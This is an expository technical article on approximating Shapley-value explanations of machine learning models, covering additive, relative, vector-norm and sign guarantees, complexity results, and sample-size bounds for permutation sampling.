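# Approximation guarantees for Shapley explanations: additive error, relative error and correct signs

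## Shapley values and four kinds of error guarantee

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s, and it is now a standard tool for explaining the output of machine learning models. There, the players are the model's input features, the payoff is the model's output on one input, and each feature receives a number as its share. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the Shapley values measure how much the applicant's income, age and debts each moved the score. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named such explanations SHAP, and their software library of the same name is now widely used.

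For most models, nobody computes Shapley values exactly, because the amount of computation in the direct calculation doubles with every added feature. Instead, software evaluates the model on a sample of feature sets and reports an estimate. How much anyone can prove about the estimate's error depends on how they define closeness to the exact value. Some kinds of closeness take little computation to guarantee, but there are others that no fast algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept.

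### The value function and the Shapley value

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, and $n$ the number of features. The value function $v$ assigns to each set $S$ of features the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. Most models require a value for every feature, so we replace the missing ones with values from a fixed reference input, called a baseline, or from the data distribution. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

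That difference usually depends on which features are already in $S$. Shapley's answer was to average it. Put the features in a random order and add them one at a time; the Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ at the moment when feature $i$ joins. With $S_\pi^i$ for the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi^i)\big].$$

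Many orders put the same set in front of $i$. A set of size $|S|$ comes first, with $i$ directly after it, in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders. Grouping the orders by that set gives the subset form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The weight equals $\frac{1}{n}$ divided by the number of sets of that size that lack $i$. So each set size from 0 to $n-1$ has total weight $\frac{1}{n}$, split equally among the sets of that size.

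A three-feature model is small enough to do by hand. Take $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$, explain the input $(1,1,1)$, and use a baseline of all zeros. Then $v$ is 0 on the empty set, on $\{2\}$ and on $\{3\}$. It is 1 on $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and 2 on the full set. The six orders give these marginal contributions:

| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
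|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Features 2 and 3 are worth 0 alone and 1 together, so whichever is added later contributes the full 1. Each is added later in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The subset form gives the same result: feature 2 adds 0 to the empty set (weight 1/3) and to $\{1\}$ (weight 1/6), and adds 1 to $\{3\}$ (weight 1/6) and to $\{1,3\}$ (weight 1/3), for a weighted sum of 0.5.

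Every row of the table sums to 2. This follows from the efficiency property, which is that the Shapley values sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$. Along any one order, each feature's marginal contribution starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel and the contributions sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$. Averaging over orders preserves this sum. Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency together with three other properties: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, interchangeable features get equal values, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

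Efficiency is a weak check on an estimate, though. For the model above, the estimates (1, 0.9, 0.1) also sum to 2, but two of them are off by 0.4.

### Why exact values are out of reach

A direct calculation needs the model's output on all $2^n$ sets of features, which is about a million for 20 features and about $10^{15}$ for 50, or some 36 years at a million evaluations a second. Faster algorithms exist for some models, such as linear regression, but complexity theory makes one very unlikely for neural networks. The relevant class, #P ("sharp P"), consists of problems that count solutions that are each easy to check, such as the true/false assignments that satisfy a given formula. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for everything in #P. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that with independent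 features, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing its average output. They also proved that both tasks are #P-hard for logistic regression, and therefore for neural networks with sigmoid activations, since a single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression. For yes/no classifiers on $n$ binary features, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that the link to counting follows directly from efficiency. If fair coin flips fill in the missing features, $v(\text{none})$ is the fraction of all inputs that the classifier accepts, so the number of accepted inputs is $2^n\big(f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i\big)$, and exact Shapley values would give an exact count. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that the problem is also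 intractable for neural networks with a fixed baseline, though the exact hardness class varies with the model and the distribution. *Verified SHAP* (2026), a recent method for neural networks, still takes #P-hardness as its premise. These results concern the worst case as $n$ grows, and a network with 12 features needs only 4,096 evaluations.

### The four guarantees

Write $\hat\phi_i$ for the estimate of $\phi_i$. An additive guarantee $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bounds the error by a fixed amount:

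$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is in the units of the model's output. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point if the output is a probability, but not if it is a log-odds score or a price. The guarantee covers one feature. To cover all $n$ features with total failure probability at most $\delta$, it is enough for each to have failure probability at most $\delta/n$, because the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate chances.

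A relative guarantee scales the permitted error to the true value's own size. Arenas and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \varepsilon\,|\phi_i|\big) \ge \tfrac34.$$

The success probability of 3/4 is a convention, since running the algorithm $k$ times and taking the median can raise it. The median falls outside the permitted interval only if at least half the runs do. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random quantities, the probability of this is at most $e^{-k/8}$, which is below 1% for 37 runs.

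A vector-norm guarantee bounds the squared error summed over all features. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, prove one of the form

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The user buys a smaller $\varepsilon$ with more model evaluations. The factor $\gamma$ belongs to the game, and it is large when a simple sum of feature effects fits $v$ badly. Suppose $\varepsilon\gamma$ is 0.01 and one feature has value 1 while the rest are close to zero. The total squared error can then reach about 0.01, and nothing stops it from landing on one feature, which would be off by 0.1. A feature whose true value is 0.002 could come out at 0.1.

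A sign guarantee requires only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is positive, negative or zero exactly when $\phi_i$ is. A feature can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of 0. For the exclusive-or of two features, explained at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, each feature adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so both Shapley values are 0. The matching guarantee for rankings requires the algorithm to determine correctly, with high probability, whether $\phi_i < \phi_j$ for two features $i$ and $j$. Arenas and colleagues study this as a separate problem, since an algorithm might conceivably find the order of the features without computing their values.

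### One estimate under each guarantee

Suppose a feature's true Shapley value is 0.002, the estimate is −0.001, and the permitted additive error is 0.01. A guarantee is a property of an algorithm over its random runs, so the table shows only whether each guarantee permits this one outcome.

| Guarantee | This estimate | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Error of 0.003 | Yes |
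| Relative, any $\varepsilon$ below 1 | Error of 0.003 / 0.002 = 150% | No |
| Vector-norm, total squared error up to 0.0001 | Adds 0.000009 to the total | Yes, if the other features together add at most 0.000091 |
| Sign | True value positive, estimate negative | No |
| Ranking, against a feature with true value and estimate both 0 | Truly higher, estimated lower | No |

For many purposes, it is sensible to judge the estimate by its additive error. If the output is a probability, 0.002 is a fifth of a percentage point, and few people would act on it. The failure matters to someone who wants to know whether the feature raised or lowered the score.

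An algorithm that always returned 0 would also satisfy the additive guarantee for this feature, with an error of 0.002. Its relative error would be 100% for every feature with a non-zero value. Always returning 0 therefore satisfies any relative guarantee with $\varepsilon \ge 1$, so only $\varepsilon < 1$ is of interest.

### Which guarantees imply which

A relative error bound $\varepsilon < 1$ guarantees the correct sign. If $\phi_i > 0$ and $|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \varepsilon\phi_i$, then $\hat\phi_i \ge (1-\varepsilon)\phi_i > 0$, and the negative case is symmetric. If $\phi_i = 0$, the permitted error is 0, so the estimate must be exactly 0. The converse is false, because an estimate of 2 for a true value of 0.002 has the correct sign but is a thousand times too large. A relative error bound also does not guarantee the correct ranking. With 10% relative error, the estimates for true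 values of 1.00 and 1.05 can be in the wrong order. For positive values, the order is guaranteed only if one true value is more than 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the other.

An additive guarantee implies a relative one only if a positive lower bound on $|\phi_i|$ is known. If $|\phi_i| \ge \tau > 0$, an additive error of at most $\varepsilon\tau$ is also at most $\varepsilon|\phi_i|$, which is the relative guarantee. In the example above, 50% relative accuracy needs an additive error of at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted 0.01. Without a known $\tau$, no additive tolerance is small enough, because for any tolerance $t$ the true value might be $t/2$ and the estimate $-t/2$, which is a relative error of 200%.

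Shapley values can be that small. Let $v$ be 1 on one hidden set of 10 features out of 20, and 0 on every other set. A feature in the hidden set raises $v$ only when the features before it are exactly the other nine, which happens in one out of 1,847,560 orders, so its value is about 0.0000005. Each of the ten features outside has the negative of this value. Returning 0 for all twenty satisfies an additive guarantee of 0.01 but gets all twenty signs wrong.

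An additive guarantee supports some claims about signs and order. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the estimate is further than $\varepsilon$ from zero, its sign is correct. If two estimates, each within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, their order is correct. The estimate of −0.001 has a tolerance of 0.01, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the true value is negative. An additive guarantee with a tolerance above zero also can't establish that a value is exactly 0, because nonzero values are compatible with the same estimate.

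The vector-norm and additive guarantees can be converted into each other, with some loss. If the total squared error is at most $\eta^2$, no single error exceeds $\eta$, and at most $\eta^2/t^2$ features can be off by $t$ or more. With $\eta = 0.1$, up to 25 features can be off by 0.02. Conversely, if $n$ features are each within $\varepsilon$, their total squared error is at most $n\varepsilon^2$.

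### NP, RP, BPP and the FPRAS

Claims that no fast algorithm can deliver some guarantee rest on three classes of yes/no problems.

- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- RP contains the problems for which some polynomial-time randomized algorithm accepts every "yes" instance with probability at least 3/4 and never accepts a "no" instance.
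- BPP relaxes RP by letting the algorithm accept a "no" instance too, with probability at most 1/4.

RP is contained in both NP and BPP. Most researchers believe that RP is strictly smaller than NP and that BPP does not contain NP. If BPP contained NP, then NP would equal RP, which is why hardness results for randomized approximation usually include the condition "unless NP = RP".

A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS, is the strongest form of the relative guarantee. For Shapley values, it is a randomized algorithm that takes a model, an input, a feature and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 3/4, its output has relative error at most $\varepsilon$. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and input and in $1/\varepsilon$. Arenas and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance. If no algorithm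 achieves this version, no FPRAS exists either.

A #P-hard problem can still have an FPRAS. One example is counting the satisfying assignments of a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs of true/false variables or their negations). The hardness of computing Shapley values exactly therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm that approximates them to within a relative error. For some classes of models, the obstacle is that a relative guarantee requires an output of exactly 0 when $\phi_i = 0$. If the relative error is below 1, the output must also be nonzero when $\phi_i \neq 0$, so checking whether the output is 0 correctly determines whether $\phi_i = 0$ with probability at least 3/4. A fast relative approximation would thus put the zero question in BPP, and for any class of models where that question is NP-hard, NP would equal RP.

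## Additive error from random sampling

A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders of the features, so the average over a random sample of orders estimates it. The sample can be far smaller than $n!$, just as an opinion poll in a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll in a small one. This algorithm, called permutation sampling, gives an additive error guarantee for any model whose output has known bounds.

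### The permutation-sampling algorithm

The algorithm needs the model $f$, the input $x$, and either a fixed baseline or a background dataset to supply values for missing features.

1. Draw a random order of the $n$ features, with all $n!$ orders equally likely.
2. Draw a random example $z$ from the background data. With a fixed baseline, $z$ is the same every time.
3. Evaluate the model on $z$.
4. Go through the features in the chosen order. For each one, replace its value in $z$ with its value in $x$, evaluate the model again, and record the change in output.
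5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are $m$ recorded changes for every feature. The estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of the $m$ changes for feature $i$.

After the last replacement, the model's input is $x$. One pass therefore takes $n+1$ model calls and yields one recorded change for each of the $n$ features.

It may look as if the algorithm is cutting a corner. The value function $v(S)$ is an average over the background data, and a pass uses a single background example. But the Shapley value is itself an average of differences of $v$, and an average of averages is one average. Write $f(x_S, z)$ for the output when the features in $S$ come from $x$ and the rest from $z$, and let $S$ be the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Then

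$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbb{E}_z f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}, z) - \mathbb{E}_z f(x_S, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,z}\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}, z) - f(x_S, z)\big].$$

The bracket on the right is the change that the algorithm records. One joint draw of an order and an example therefore gives an unbiased estimate of $\phi_i$, though any single estimate may be far off.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses "1 OR 1" to criticise methods that remove one feature at a time. These methods give both inputs zero credit because the other 1 keeps the output at 1. If missing values are drawn uniformly from 0 and 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/8. Permutation sampling then has eight equally likely passes (two feature orders times four background examples). The output changes only if the background example is (0, 0), and the feature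 that comes first then gets the whole change of 1. Feature 1 therefore gets 1 in one of the eight passes and 0 in the other seven, which averages to 1/8.

Averaging over $K$ background examples for each order would also give an unbiased estimate, but it wastes model calls. Let $V_\pi$ be the part of the variance that comes from the choice of order, and $V_z$ the part that comes from the background example once the order is fixed. With $m$ orders, the variance of the estimate is $V_\pi/m + V_z/(mK)$. For a total budget of $B = mK$ passes, this equals $(KV_\pi + V_z)/B$, which is smallest at $K = 1$.

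Because the two outputs in a difference share the same $z$, every recorded change for a feature $i$ that the model ignores is exactly 0. Using different background examples for the two outputs would leave noise. Sharing $z$ also makes the changes in a pass sum to $f(x) - f(z)$, so with a fixed baseline the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orders the algorithm has drawn. This applies to baseline and interventional value functions. Conditional value functions need background examples that fit the known features, which are much harder to draw.

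### Where the algorithm came from

The idea is nearly as old as the Shapley value. Irwin Mann and Shapley used random simulation to estimate the voting power of players in large voting games, a few years before Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality now used to bound the error. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) point out in *Approximating power indices* that this early work did not fully analyze its confidence intervals, and they provide that analysis for voting games. In the same year, Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published the algorithm for general games as ApproShapley.

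In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought random sampling of feature orders to machine learning, crediting the 2009 algorithm to Castro and his co-authors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier method retrained the classifier on every subset of the features, which is impractical for more than a handful. Their 2010 method uses a single trained classifier and averages over the values of the missing features.

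According to Musco and Witter, the first sampling methods drew a separate sample for each player. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, observed that one order can be used for all players without weakening the bound, which cuts the number of model calls nearly in half. Much of the later work tries to use each call more efficiently. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) survey this work in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*. Some methods sample each set size separately, others estimate the values of whole sets rather than marginal contributions, and others fit a simpler game and compute its Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to sampled sets, is in the last group.

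### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the mean of $m$ independent draws of a quantity that always lies in an interval of width $r$. For the recorded changes of one feature, whose mean is $\phi_i$, it gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, a change in output lies between −1 and 1, so $r = 2$ and the right-hand side is $2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/2)$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

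$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The number of features does not appear, nor does anything about the model except the limits on its output.

The guarantee covers all $n$ features at once if each is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/n$, which raises the number of passes to $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2n/\delta)$. The changes recorded in one pass are not independent of each other, since they sum to $f(x) - f(z)$, but the bound still holds. Hoeffding's inequality is applied to one feature at a time, so it requires independence only between passes. The union bound then extends the guarantee to all $n$ features by adding their failure probabilities, which doesn't require independence.

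Take 100 features, an error of at most 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05. A single feature needs 73,778 orders. All 100 need $20{,}000 \times \ln(4{,}000)$, or about 165,900 orders, and at 101 calls per order that is about 16.8 million model calls. The tolerance drives this figure:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Orders for all 100 features | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,659 | 168,000 |
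| 0.05 | 6,636 | 670,000 |
| 0.01 | 165,881 | 16.8 million |
| 0.001 | 16.6 million | 1.7 billion |

Making the estimates ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many calls. The other two parameters affect the number of orders much less. Lowering the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it by 47%, and doubling the number of features to 200 raises it by 8%, although each order then takes about twice as many calls.

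In complexity theory, permutation sampling is an additive FPRAS, which *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) defines as an FPRAS with additive instead of relative error. The paper's players are rows in a database, and the payoff is whether a yes/no query holds. Adding a row changes the payoff by −1, 0 or 1, so 41,589 random orders give an error of at most 0.01 with probability 3/4 for any query, even one whose exact Shapley values are intractable to compute.

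The additive guarantee can be of very little use. In the single-coalition game, with its one hidden set of 10 features out of 20, the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ requires about 133,700 orders. An order reveals the hidden set only if its first ten features are exactly that set, which has probability 1 in 184,756. So in nearly half of all runs, every sampled output is zero and the algorithm returns 0 for every feature. The guarantee still holds because the true values are far below 0.01.

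### The range of the output

The number of orders grows with $r^2$, so the tolerance matters as a fraction of the range. Suppose a classifier's log-odds score runs from −10 to 10. Changes in the score then lie in an interval of width 40, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 400 times as many orders as it does for a probability. A tolerance of 0.2 is 1% of the output's width, as 0.01 is for a probability, so it requires the same 165,881 orders.

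Many networks have no proven limit on their log-odds scores (logits), so Hoeffding's inequality gives no error bound for them. Maleki and colleagues point out that no error bound is possible for an arbitrary game without some outside information about it. The largest change seen in the sample can't replace a proven limit, because the sample may miss rare, large changes. For example, if a feature changes the output by a million in one order out of a million, and not at all in the others, its Shapley value is 1, but a sample of 100,000 orders has a 90% chance of showing only zeros.

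Explaining the probability instead of the logit restores the limits on how much a feature can change the output, but it also changes the game. The Shapley values of a probability are not a rescaled version of the Shapley values of its logit. A user who cares about the logit can sometimes find tighter limits for particular features. The error bound holds for each feature with its own range $r_i$, as in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022), so a feature that can only change the score slightly needs fewer samples for the same error.

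### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's count is large enough for the worst distribution on the interval, in which half of the changes are −1 and half are +1. Real features rarely behave like that. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the recorded changes is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives $m \ge \sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, which Maleki and colleagues propose as an alternative. It has a weakness, which is that the count grows with $1/\delta$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$. Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and a limit $b$ on how far a single change can lie from the mean:

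$$m \ge \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2b}{3\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For outputs in $[0,1]$, $b$ is at most 2. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the other numbers as before, the three inequalities require:

| Inequality | Orders for one feature | Orders for all 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 73,778 | 165,881 |
| Chebyshev | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 1,230 | 2,765 |

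Bernstein's bound reduces the number of calls in the 100-feature example from 16.8 million to about 280,000. In the worst case, with $\sigma = 1$, it requires less than 1% more orders than Hoeffding's.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is realistic for some models. Suppose that adding a feature never lowers the output. Every change then lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the change itself, and the variance is at most $\phi_i$. The Shapley values sum to at most 1, so the average variance over 100 features is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. Maleki and colleagues have a similar theorem, in which the error grows with $\sqrt r$ rather than $r$ when the Shapley value is small compared with the range. Its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many samples to draw.

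In practice nobody knows $\sigma$ beforehand. Empirical Bernstein bounds solve this by using the sample variance $s^2$ and paying for the uncertainty in it. One version states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(3/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{3r\ln(3/\delta)}{m}.$$

If the sample standard deviations are 0.1, about 9,200 orders are enough for all 100 features. That is more than three times the number needed when the variance is known, but one-eighteenth of the number Hoeffding's bound requires. Anyone who checks the bound repeatedly and stops sampling once it is small enough has to divide $\delta$ among the checks.

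*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applies Bennett's inequality to valuing training examples. Its method estimates the difference in value between every pair of examples and uses a variance bound to set the number of groups it samples.

### Paired orders and separate set sizes

One way to lower the variance with little extra computation is to follow each order with its reverse, so that a feature that joins early in the first joins late in the second. In the earlier model $x_1 + x_2x_3$, feature 2 adds 1 only if it joins after feature 3. This happens in exactly one order of each pair, so averaging over a single pair gives the exact value of 0.5. A single pair also gives exact values for any model that is a sum of single-feature effects and two-feature interactions.

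Pairing can also be useless. Consider a majority vote of three features, explained at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. A feature changes the outcome exactly when it joins second, and the second feature in an order is also second in the reverse order. The reverse order therefore adds no information, though it takes as many model evaluations as a new random order. In general, pairing improves a feature's estimate if its changes in an order and in the reverse order are negatively correlated. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for estimators that sample sets instead of orders and pair each set with its complement. Pairing lowers their total squared error whenever the product of the outputs on a set and its complement is positive on average, which is always true if the output never changes sign. In the paper's experiments, pairing could make the estimates worse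 when outputs took both signs.

Hoeffding's inequality does not take the lower variance of the pairs into account. The average of a pair still lies between −1 and 1, so the formula gives 165,881 pairs, which doubles the number of calls. To get a better guarantee from the lower variance, one must treat each pair's average as a single observation and apply a Bernstein bound to it.

Another approach uses the subset form of the Shapley value, in which each set size from 0 to $n-1$ has weight $1/n$. It estimates the average marginal contribution separately for each size and then averages the $n$ results, so differences between sizes add no noise. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* proves that the variance is never higher than that of permutation sampling if the samples are divided among the sizes to minimise it.

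Hoeffding's inequality allows a different range for each draw, so we can use it to calculate how much sampling by set size improves the guarantee. Let $r_k$ be the range of the feature's marginal contributions to sets of size $k$, and draw samples at each size in proportion to $r_k$. The bound is then the same as before, except that the average of the $r_k$ replaces the overall range. Maleki and colleagues study games in which $v(S)$ lies between two fixed multiples of the size of $S$. Their limit on $r_k$ grows in proportion to $k+1$, so the average range is about half of the largest, and about a quarter of the samples give the same guarantee.

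Their own analysis claims a larger improvement, but I would not rely on it. It bounds the error at each size separately and adds the results. In the last step it uses $\sum_k (k+1)$ as an upper bound on $\big(\sum_k (k+1)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$, but the first is smaller. For two players, the values are 3 and 4.16. Correcting this step worsens the bound by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$, which removes the advantage over plain sampling in large games.

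Sampling by size requires separate samples for each feature, so $n$ features need about $2mn$ calls, while shared orders need $m(n+1)$. Rotating a random order avoids the extra calls, because its $n$ cyclic shifts put every feature in every position exactly once. Stratified SVARM, the method of *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), instead averages the outputs $v(S)$ themselves, grouped by set size, so that each model call can inform the estimates of many features. If the variance within each group stays below a constant, its mean squared error after $T$ calls is of order $\log n/(T - n\log n)$, compared with $n/T$ for permutation sampling with a constant variance. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Stratified SVARM, because the variance of marginal contributions often shrinks as features are added. In the models above where a feature never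 lowers the output, this variance is at most $1/n$ when averaged over the features, and the average squared error of permutation sampling is then at most about $1/T$.

### Intervals from the central limit theorem

Software that reports an uncertainty for a Shapley estimate usually gives the interval $\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt m$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of a sample mean approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Castro, Gómez and Tejada based their error analysis on the same reasoning. These intervals are narrow. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, they require 385 orders for one feature. After the correction for multiple features, they require about 1,200 for all 100 features, less than half the number that Bernstein's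 inequality requires.

Maleki and colleagues object that the central limit theorem describes the limit of infinitely many samples. For a finite sample, the interval's true coverage differs from 95% by an amount that depends on the unknown distribution of the changes. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds this difference, but applying it requires some knowledge of that distribution.

The normal interval can fail when a feature rarely changes the output. Suppose the model outputs 1 if all 100 features have their values from $x$, and 0 otherwise. A feature changes the output only if it joins last, so its Shapley value is 0.01. After 100 random orders, there is a 37% chance that a given feature has never been last. Its recorded changes are then all 0, so the sample standard deviation is 0 and the nominal 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, which misses the true value. Hoeffding's interval for the same sample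 is $\pm 0.27$, which contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use. By 10,000 orders, each feature has been last about 100 times and the normal interval works well.

In experiments on ordinary cases, the exact bounds prescribed more samples than were needed. Bachrach and colleagues ran their Hoeffding-based algorithm 10,000 times on each of several random weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, small enough to compute the exact values. In one 10-player game, they allowed 2.5% of estimates to have an error above 0.025, but only 0.001% of the Shapley estimates did. In other games, a quarter of the prescribed samples or slightly fewer still met the target. Much of the excess arises because Hoeffding's count allows for a variance of 0.25, while the recorded zeros and ones have a variance of about 0.08 for a voter with the average Shapley value in a 12-player game, 1/12. Bachrach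 and colleagues still recommend the exact intervals for anyone who compares many players, since small errors in the stated confidence add up over repeated use.

### Lower bounds on model calls

These results require random sampling. Suppose a deterministic algorithm estimates the Shapley value of one feature out of 100 with a million model calls, and every call returns 0. The model could be 0 everywhere, in which case the feature's value is 0. It could also output 1 on every set that contains the feature, except the sets the algorithm queried, and 0 on all other sets. The Shapley value gives equal weight to 100 set sizes, and a million calls can cover at most the four smallest sizes, the four largest and a fraction of one more, so the feature's value in this second model is at least 0.91. The algorithm gives the same estimate for both models, so it is off by at least 0.45 on one of them.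 A randomized algorithm avoids this problem because nobody can know in advance which sets it will query and design the model's exceptions to match.

Bachrach and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for the Banzhaf index, the average marginal contribution when all sets are equally likely. Even in voting games, where adding a player never lowers the value, a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $2^n/\sqrt n$ queries to get an error below $c/\sqrt n$, for some constant $c$.

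They also proved that no randomized algorithm with polynomially many queries can achieve an error that shrinks faster than every polynomial in $1/n$, such as $2^{-\sqrt n}$. The proof hides a player's influence in a few randomly chosen sets, which a polynomial number of queries will almost certainly miss. The limit is on queries, not computing time, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. They conclude that their algorithm is close to optimal, but this is true only in a coarse sense, because the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that needs $1/\varepsilon$ queries instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

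A standard argument from statistics closes that gap for black-box models. Let $v$ be 0 on every set without feature $i$. On each set with feature $i$, a coin flipped in advance determines the value, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, except at the few smallest and largest sizes, where $v$ is also 0. There are so many sets of each remaining size that the Shapley value is almost exactly the coin's probability of heads times the share of sizes that use the coin. Each new query reveals at most one flip. To estimate the Shapley value within $\varepsilon$, an algorithm must therefore distinguish a coin whose heads probability is slightly more than $\varepsilon$ above one half from one equally far below, which takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ flips. So no method of choosing sets can beat the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate on every model, and permutation sampling matches the bound up to a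 constant factor for a single feature.

For all features together, Li and colleagues prove that order $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ calls suffice to keep the Euclidean length of the error vector, and therefore each feature's error, below $\varepsilon$. This removes the factor of $\log n$ from the permutation-sampling count, but the $1/\varepsilon^2$ remains.

The coin-flip argument applies only when there are far more feature sets than queries and the model has no structure. With few features, evaluating every set takes fewer model calls than sampling with a guarantee. For a fixed baseline, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's count for all features exceeds $2^n$ calls up to $n = 21$. With more features, structure can help: if a model has no interactions among more than two features, 5,050 coefficients describe the whole game for 100 features, and enough outputs to determine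 them give the Shapley values exactly. Pelegrina and colleagues fit such simplified games to sampled outputs of arbitrary models. When the model has larger interactions, the error depends on how well the simplified game fits, which they measure by experiment.

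## What sampling needs from the data distribution

The Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling requires each recorded change in value to have the Shapley value as its mean, so an algorithm has to fill in the missing features exactly as the value function is defined. With a fixed baseline, this takes no data. Conditional values require random draws from the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, and it is usually impossible to draw from that distribution exactly.

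### The three value functions

Let $f(x_S, z)$ again be the output when the features in $S$ come from $x$ and the rest from $z$. For a fixed reference input $r$ and a random data point $z$, the baseline, interventional and conditional value functions are

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, r), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\, f(x_S, z), \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big].$$

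If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions are the same. Otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, suppose $x_1$ is a fair bit, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and the model outputs $x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$ and a baseline of zeros, the baseline Shapley values are 1 and 0, and the interventional values are 0.5 and 0. The conditional values are both 0.25, because either feature alone determines the output.

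People disagree about whether the second feature should get any credit. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts one argument for interventional values, which is that they always give zero to a feature the model doesn't use. The argument against them is that they depend on the model's output for impossible inputs, such as $(1,0)$ here. Most software computes interventional values. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package mainly estimates these, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones.

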